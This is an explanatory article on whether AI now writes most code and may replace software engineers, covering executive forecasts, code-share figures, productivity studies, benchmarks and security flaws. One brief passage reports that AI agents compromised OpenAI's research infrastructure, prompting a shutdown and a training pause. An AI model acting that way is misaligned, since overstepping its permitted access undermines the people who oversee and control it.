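# Will AI soon write most code and automate software engineering jobs?

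## What was predicted, and how much code AI now writes

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. Since 2021 they have had increasing help from large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, including code. Technology executives have predicted since 2024 that these systems would soon write nearly all code, and some have added that companies would then need far fewer engineers. AI does now write nearly all code at a few companies, though this happened later than predicted. Testing the prediction about jobs requires separate evidence on employment.

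### How software gets made

A program consists of code, which is instructions written in a formal language such as Python. An engineer changes some of the code, runs tests, and saves the related changes together as a commit. The engineer then sends one or more commits to colleagues as a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main program. A reviewer reads the proposal, often asks for corrections, and approves or rejects it. Adding the approved code to the main program is called merging. From time to time the team packages the merged code as a release, the version that users get. Besides typing code, much of an engineer's job is working out what the program should do, finding out why it doesn't do it, and fitting new code to code that other people wrote.

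The first widely used AI coding tools were a kind of autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub introduced in 2021, suggested the next line or block, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. With chatbots, people described what they wanted and pasted the answer into their files. Coding agents go further. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A person describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model requests an action, such as searching the files, editing one or running the tests. A surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model reports that the task is complete. Some agents then commit the changes or open a pull request. The person may approve every step or look only at the end.

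### Older forecasts that programming would end

People have predicted the end of programming since at least the 1950s. IBM's 1954 preliminary report on FORTRAN, an early language that let scientists write formulas instead of machine instructions, said it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". In the early 1980s the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. He hoped office workers would use fourth-generation languages to describe the report or screen they wanted and leave the procedure to the computer. The Last One, a British program generator released in 1981, was supposedly the last program anyone would need. Some of these tools worked well. Compilers took over the work of translating programs into machine instructions, which people had done by hand, and spreadsheets let office workers do things that had once required a programmer. But demand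 for software grew, and programmers used the new languages to build bigger programs. This history is a reason for caution about current forecasts, but a limited one, because none of the older tools could take a bug report and return a working fix.

### What executives have predicted since 2024

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that the industry's job was to make computers that people could instruct in human language, so that nobody would have to program. He thought it was wrong to advise every child to learn to code. In December 2024 Marc Benioff, head of the business-software company Salesforce, said on the podcast *20VC* that Salesforce would add no software engineers in 2025 because AI had raised its engineering teams' productivity by more than 30 percent.

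In a January 2025 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that the year would bring an AI agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" (quoted in Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). In April, he predicted that AI would do "maybe half the development" for one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025).

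OpenAI's leaders mostly made predictions about programming contests. Sam Altman said in Tokyo in February 2025 that an internal model ranked around 50th in the world at competitive programming and might reach first place by the end of the year. Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, said the next month that 2025 would be the year AI passed humans at competitive programming for good. This forecast proved largely accurate. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which no human team managed. But contest problems are short and self-contained, and a computer can check the answers.

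Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made the forecast that people still argue about. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), a transcript dated 10 March 2025, he said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He was less certain about the next step, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Retellings usually drop the "may". Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what the program is for, make the overall design decisions, and judge whether a design is secure. AI would make programmers more productive as long as they were needed for this work, but he thought it would eventually take over that work too.

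Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, disagreed within days. Fore quotes his estimate of 20 to 30 percent and his argument that a company with more productive programmers wins customers and can build more products.

Amodei's dated forecast and Krishna's reply were about how much code AI would write, while Benioff was talking about hiring. The two subjects were mixed again in February 2026, when Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, suggested that the job title "software engineer" could disappear by the end of the year, as Munis (2026) reported in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*. Four months earlier, Cherny had told NPR that an engineer should review every line of code, according to Michigan Public. A company can use AI to write most of its code without cutting jobs. Anthropic's Krishna Rao said in 2026 that the company had hired many more people while AI wrote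 over 90 percent of its code, though TechSpot contrasted this with the tens of thousands of layoffs at Block, Meta, Amazon and other firms.

Nearly all these speakers had something to sell. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI, and Salesforce was promoting its Agentforce AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents, and Anthropic had launched Claude Code the month before Amodei's forecast. Meta earns its money from advertising, but in April 2025 it was courting developers for its Llama models. IBM sells both coding assistants and a great deal of human consulting. The forecasts could still be right, but they came from people who had a reason to estimate high as well as early access to the best systems.

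### Whether Amodei's forecast came true

Amodei referred to "the code" without naming a company. If he meant all code everywhere, his prediction of 90 percent between June and September 2025 did not come true. Google, which builds its own models and has every reason to use them, put its share of AI-written code at 50 percent that fall, so the rest of the industry is very unlikely to have reached 90 percent. He predicted "essentially all" for March 2026, and Google reported 75 percent the following month.

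The best independent measurement uses older data. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, the small self-contained blocks from which programs are built. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. The classifier separated the two groups well, scoring 0.96 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. They then ran it on code that about 160,000 developers had contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France, and 20 percent in India, with lower rates in China and Russia. Krishna's 20 to 30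 percent was about right when he spoke but turned out to be a poor forecast.

The only evidence for 2026 is indirect. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that agents leave, such as a co-author line in a commit or a file of instructions for the agent. They estimated that 22 to 29 percent of projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. This may undercount AI use, because users can switch off many of the traces and autocomplete leaves none. The estimate also does not measure how much of each project's code came from an agent. Later in the year, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

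The volume of code is stronger evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites GitHub's totals in a footnote, with roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The 2025 figure averages about 19 million a week, so the weekly number rose about fourteenfold. If people now made 19 million commits a week without AI, matching the 2025 average for all commits, with or without AI, those would be only 7 percent of the new total. This estimate is rough because the two totals may not count quite the same things, other automated programs also make commits, and an agent may save its work in many small pieces. Still, a rise that large is hard to explain by people writing code by hand.

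John Gruber reached a similar view in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), on the first anniversary of the forecast. He had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it, but he now thought AI might well have written 90 percent of that day's lines of code. In his view, Amodei's mistake was to make it sound as if AI would simply take over the coding people already did. Gruber thought much of the AI's code went into apps and services that nobody would have written before, while people perhaps wrote about as much code as ever.

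In late 2026, AI most likely writes more than half of all new code. A share of 90 percent is plausible for all code pushed to GitHub, but it looks too high for the code that ordinary companies put into their products, given that Google was at 75 percent in the spring. No published count settles the number.

Amodei has defended a narrower reading, in which the forecast was about Anthropic and companies like it. In an October 2025 interview with Benioff, he said the 90 percent figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether that meant all of the company's code, he said it held "on many teams", not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines across the company and 90 percent on a minority of teams. It drew on public statements and private conversations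 with Anthropic employees. Counting scripts that were run once and thrown away would bring the company-wide share closer to 90 percent, but few people include those when they talk about the code an engineer has written. Redwood expected the forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

Anthropic's later numbers mostly support Redwood's analysis. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines of code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Amodei was therefore predicting a rise to 90 percent within half a year, starting from a few percent at his own company. The footnote on method makes the same distinction as Redwood, explaining that leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code, while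 the 80 percent covered only merged lines. Anthropic calls the 80 percent figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic reported in the November 2026 amendment to its prospectus for selling shares to the public that Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions in September. Redwood had asked for a number in a document more careful than an interview, and a securities filing meets that request because false statements in it carry legal penalties. If "contributions" means merged lines, Anthropic passed 90 percent between 14 and 18 months after the forecast. On the reading most favourable to him, Amodei was right about the direction, but the change took at least twice as long as he had allowed.

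The filing also reports that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that one quarter earlier, the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code as in 2024. Output may have risen more than fivefold in three months, or the two figures may be measured differently. A few people running large numbers of agents can pull an average far above the typical engineer's output. Anthropic warned that even the factor of 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. The figures also don't show whether the extra code ends up in finished software.

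The two numbers in the filing are also hard to reconcile. If output per engineer is 45 times its old level and 90 percent of it is credited to AI, the remaining 10 percent is still 4.5 times the old output. Anthropic's engineers are surely not typing 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024, when they typed nearly everything. If they typed the same amount as then, their share would be 1/45, or about 2 percent. Either Claude's true share is well above 90 percent or much of the remainder was also machine-generated.

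### Other companies, and why the shares are hard to compare

Google has published the longest series of figures. AI generated 25 percent of its new code in October 2024, 50 percent by fall 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result in each case, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models wrote or co-wrote about as large a share of its code as Anthropic's 80 percent. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guessed in April 2025 that software had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories. An early study cited by Robbes and colleagues found that Meta's autocomplete tool generated 8 percent of company-wide code, but the study predates coding agents and doesn't show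 how much of Meta's code AI writes now. Zuckerberg's "half" was a forecast for a single project.

| Whose code | Date | AI's share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US open-source Python | End of 2024 | 29% | Functions that a classifier labels as AI-written (Daniotti and colleagues) |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in its repositories, by Nadella's spoken estimate |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, by an outside estimate (Redwood Research) |
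| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and developers reviewed (The Decoder) |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | About 80% | Code that its models wrote or co-wrote (*RSI Is the New AGI*) |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines credited to Claude (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Code contributions" (Europa Press) |

The companies can't be fairly ranked by this table, because a share of commits and a share of lines can differ widely for the same work. A single commit may hold two lines or two thousand. The counting method also makes a large difference to Google's own figures. In June 2024 its researchers wrote that AI completed half of code characters, counting accepted suggestions against what people typed by hand. Four months later, the company's headline figure put AI's share of new code at a quarter.

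Credit is even harder to assign when a person and an agent work together. With autocomplete, a company can count the characters that the programmer accepted. But an agent may write a whole pull request, which an engineer then sends back for changes and partly rewrites. A co-author line in the commit records that AI took part, but not how much of the final code it wrote.

None of these rules counts the work of directing the AI. An engineer who spends a morning deciding what to build and an afternoon checking the result is counted as having written no code. Estimates of AI's share of the work, rather than of the code, are lower. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The independent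 programmer Simon Willison told NPR that AI might well write a high percentage of code while as many people as before, or more, are still needed, because an engineer's job is to deliver systems that solve problems.

Amodei now says much the same about his own forecast. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel pointed out that compilers already write all the machine instructions in modern software, yet nobody measures productivity that way. Amodei agreed and called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion". He thinks going from 90 to 100 percent of lines makes a big difference to productivity. The next stages are for AI to do 90 and then 100 percent of the tasks an engineer does today, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos. Even then, he said, engineers could move on to new, higher-level work. He also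 expects demand for engineers to fall by 90 percent at a later stage, but gave no date for it.

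## Does more AI-written code mean more finished software?

AI-written code does lead to more finished software, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in code. Among more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, AI tools raised the number of commits by about 180 percent and releases by about 30 percent. An earlier experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower. That result was probably correct for those programmers and the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

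### Timing programmers with and without AI

The slowdown result comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large, mature open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own hours, including time spent on corrections after review. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces couldn't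 make AI look more productive.

In a study of 16 developers by Becker and colleagues, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the sample was small and the interval nearly reaches zero, and the researchers warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The roughly 40-point gap between the time savings developers believed they had made and the measured slowdown is the more lasting finding.

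METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut completion time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38 percent decrease to a 9 percent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 percent decrease to a 9 percent increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out zero effect.

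METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment can only compare tasks that people submit, so it misses issues like these, where AI saves the most time. Some developers also failed to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

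The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than the estimates, but the data can't show by how much. Better pay might have helped, since METR had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour. But the problem would still grow as the tools improved, so METR decided to change the design. One option is to assign each developer, instead of each task, to a group with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

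Surveying programmers avoids the refusals but again relies on their beliefs, which can differ from measurements. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. Respondents said AI had made them about three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed rises more than value when people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully report an enormous speed-up, even though the dashboard hardly mattered.

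Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

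### From lines of code to releases

Records of programmers' output don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to work without AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) combined public GitHub activity with internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Their matched event study paired each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They used the previous year to avoid a comparison group that included many people whose AI use went unrecorded. They then measured how far the two groups' output had diverged 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

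Demirer and colleagues estimated the effects separately for autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The last column is the total of the three percentages, expressed as a multiple of output without AI.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
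| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

People may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make the tool look better than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro had no lasting increase in commits, but new users of Docker, which packages programs so they run on any machine, had a lasting increase of 23 percent. Even if that entire increase were bias, most of the 109 percent increase for supervised agents would remain.

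The release figure is the weakest in the table. The estimate excludes most programmers in the sample because they had published no release before adopting AI. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, but the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's supervised agents were close to zero. Agents working alone can't publish releases, so they add nothing to the total. A count of releases also doesn't show how much is in each one. A team that releases monthly could double the features in each release without changing its count.

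Apple's app store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. In Google's app store, the number of new apps recovered modestly after a long decline. But total use of each month's new releases over their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025.

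People are publishing more software, but the extra apps have found few users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps are poor or users aren't finding the good ones. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. A program that saves twenty accountants an hour a day, for example, would never appear in an app store.

### Why the gains shrink on the way

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort. Commits become a pull request only after somebody has checked that they belong together, for example. If AI multiplies the output of one stage and people put the same effort as before into the next, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

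[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output has grown, so ten times the code means A = 10. θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the next stage depends on that output. With θ = 0.5, a 1 percent increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5 percent. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, is on human effort. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace that effort. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. ρ (rho) is σ rewritten in the form the formula needs.

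If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and σ is 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated, then ρ is −3. For ten times the code, A^ρ is 0.001 and the bracket is 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.26, so output at the next stage rises by 26 percent. Doubling the code would raise output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by hardly more than 26 percent. If σ were 1, the formula would reduce to A^θ, ten times the code would give 3.16 times the output, and output could grow without limit as code increased.

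Demirer and colleagues fitted both parameters to the autocomplete results, since autocomplete helps only with the typing. Their best fit was θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25, which means no stage can pass on a gain of more than 1.59 times. Starting from the 228 percent increase in lines and applying the formula five times gives increases of 55, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent for the later stages. The measured increases were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent. The match is good, but they fitted two parameters to only five results and assume that every stage works alike. They call the model highly stylized. The value of 0.25 is one way to summarise the shrinking gains they measured.

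The ceiling also depends on people's effort staying fixed, but a programmer who types less has more time to review. In this model, if review effort grows as fast as the code, output does too. AI agents also already help with the later stages directly. Supervised agents had much larger effects on files, commits and pull requests than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes lines. Agents working alone, which open pull requests themselves, had effects far above the prediction on pull requests but not on files or commits. Better code would also help if each change took less time to check. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of the later work.

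### A company that doubled its pull requests

One company has already tried to get around the limit on review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, doubling in the tenth month after the announcement.

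Not all of that increase is due to AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. Other methods gave smaller effects, some of them statistically uncertain, so the evidence that AI increased output is stronger than the evidence for how much. Starting to use AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 12 percent at first, and most of the gain came over the following months. The company's better models also arrived during those months, and the data can't separate the effect of better tools from that of more practice.

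The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The engineers are unlikely to have just been gaming their target for pull requests, since they could have done that by making each one smaller. These figures don't show how much customers gained from the extra code.

The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

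Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed about flat. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. Slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more, wouldn't show up in this measure. Judging defects and security also requires separate evidence.

### Why the studies give such different answers

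These results conflict less than they seem to. METR's first trial used models from early 2025, while He and colleagues' data run to April 2026, after much better agents had appeared. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on commits jumped among its earliest users after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025.

AI's effect on output also depends on the kind of project. METR's first volunteers knew their huge, old programs intimately and had to meet strict standards, so there was little AI could do to help. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so its results are closer to a best case than an average.

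Much of the remaining difference between the studies' results comes from what the researchers measured. METR timed fixed tasks, while He and colleagues counted pull requests. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests rose, by about 150 percent, but most of that increase didn't carry through to releases. He and colleagues didn't measure releases, so the company they studied could have doubled its pull requests and still shipped only somewhat more software.

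By late 2026, AI very probably makes most programmers faster. The best estimate is still that it increases the amount of finished software by tens of percent. That estimate is based on people who adopted AI in 2025 or earlier, so it may already be too low.

### What programmers say

Mike Judge, a veteran developer, made the sceptics' case in a September 2025 essay, *Where's the Shovelware?* For several weeks he had used coin flips, as METR had, to decide when to use AI in his own work, and he was about 21 percent slower with it. If agents made programmers so productive, he asked, where were all the new apps? Many have since appeared in Apple's store, but they lack users, so part of his doubt remains. Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig programming language, goes further, and his project refuses all AI-written contributions.

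Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, took the other side in January 2026. He described finishing weeks of work in hours, and argued that writing code by hand no longer made sense for most projects, except for fun.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that agents had been more hindrance than help in building a small language model. By January he reported that the share of his coding done by agents had risen from about 20 percent in November to 80 percent in December. He still complained that they made wrong assumptions and wrote bloated code, and he advised watching them closely.

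Most programmers seem to have settled on something similar. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its survey that summer. Some 62 percent viewed AI tools favourably. While 48 percent said they trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, only 7 percent trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. A year earlier, according to Tech Brew (2025), 46 percent distrusted AI's accuracy. The 87 percent whom Stack Overflow counts as trusting AI, up from 31 percent, include people who trust it only for low-risk work or when they can check it.

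Programmers now use AI routinely. Antipov (2026), in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, reports from the same survey that 83 percent use at least one AI tool. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73 percent of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. They mostly use AI to write code in areas they know (67 percent) and to find bugs (61 percent). Only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, which fits the finding that AI's gains are largest at the start of the process. As Our World in Data points out, frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents may not represent programmers in general.

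The survey is less informative about fear for jobs, because the most common reason for deliberately avoiding AI, which Antipov puts at 17 percent, combined the fear of losing skills with the fear of training one's own replacement. In a 2026 survey of technology workers, not all of them programmers, four in ten were worried about losing their job (Lenny's Newsletter, 2026).

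## How much software engineering AI can do without a person

Coding agents can now finish many tasks that would take an engineer several hours, but they still fail often. At Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the code, people are involved in nearly nine out of ten changes. AI is probably speeding up AI research too, at least at Anthropic, though outsiders can't check most of the key evidence.

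### What coding benchmarks measure

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a set way of grading the answers. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project has since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change, called a patch. Epoch AI explains that a grading program then runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the human fix and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The other set passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something.

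SWE-bench leaves out much of an engineer's job. Someone has already found and described each problem, and the fixes are small, averaging about 17 changed lines in a sample METR (2026) examined. The tests also can't detect when working code is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of the patches. But the maintainers came from only three projects, and SWE-bench doesn't let an AI revise a rejected patch as a human contributor could.

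Epoch AI once considered the error rate relatively low but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly, without guessing what the faulty tests required, would therefore score only about 84 percent. OpenAI also found that some of the problems and their solutions were in the models' training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

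Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a test closer to real code review. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers. The checklist covers whether the change works, leaves other features intact, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. Some items are "blockers", which a patch must satisfy, and the others carry different weights.

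Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The following month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. Roughly speaking, the best model falls short of a maintainer's standard about half the time on problems chosen to be hard. Maintainers also send back many first attempts by people. Epoch AI has not vouched for the benchmark and labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

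### What agents finish at OpenAI

Records of real work avoid the artificially tidy tasks found in benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to agents. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly involves spotting known signs of trouble, while inference code has to be both correct and very fast, and a small mistake can spoil it.

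These are a vendor's figures about its own product. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and presumably keep those they expect an agent to botch, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks, in which case the rate understates the improvement. Agents can also be expensive, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on them.

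Longer tasks usually need some human help. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully from January to July required at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI figures summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

A company may also want a person to monitor AI agents for reasons other than the agents' level of skill. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

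### Security flaws and defects

Code that works can still have security holes. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 200 features from open-source projects where the human author had accidentally introduced a security hole. They removed each feature, asked agents to write it again, and tested whether the new code worked and whether it had the hole. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 percent of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5 percent, so about five in six of its working solutions were unsafe. Warning the agent about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

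The researchers chose all 200 tasks because human programmers had failed on them, so the results don't show that AI is worse than people at security. The study is better evidence that agents make the same kinds of mistakes as people, and that somebody who accepts code because it runs will miss most of the security flaws.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Relative to the comparison projects, warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by about 30 percent after adoption, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by about 41 percent. Some of the extra warnings reflect the larger amount of code. Projects also produced code faster at first, but that gain faded within months, while the extra warnings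 and complexity persisted.

Data from a company's own product points the same way. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported in December 2025 that across 470 open-source pull requests, its tool found 10.8 problems per AI-assisted pull request and 6.5 per human one. CodeRabbit profits from worry about AI-written code, and its tool may be better at spotting the mistakes AI makes than those people make.

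AI-written code probably had more defects than human code in 2025. All three datasets predate the current models. The rate of reverts at the software company He and colleagues studied stayed flat up to April 2026, which is mild evidence that the problem has not got worse.

### Why automating code doesn't automate research

AI companies care about coding agents partly because their own researchers write so much code. But researchers also decide which ideas to test, design the experiments and interpret the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that without computing power for these experiments, researchers can't find out which of their ideas work. If AI made coding instant, a researcher who used to spend half the day on it would have twice as much time for everything else, but would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

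In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. He started from the company's report that contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. (The later 45-fold figure has a different baseline, so it can't simply replace the 8.) Kwa used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

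Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work. β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa set at one half. If C grows 8-fold and N stays the same, Y grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Research progress grows by less than researchers' productivity, because it also depends on compute. Kwa borrowed a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made researchers 2.83 times as productive and compute stayed fixed, overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77). Doubling the speed of progress would take researchers who were 3.5 times as productive.

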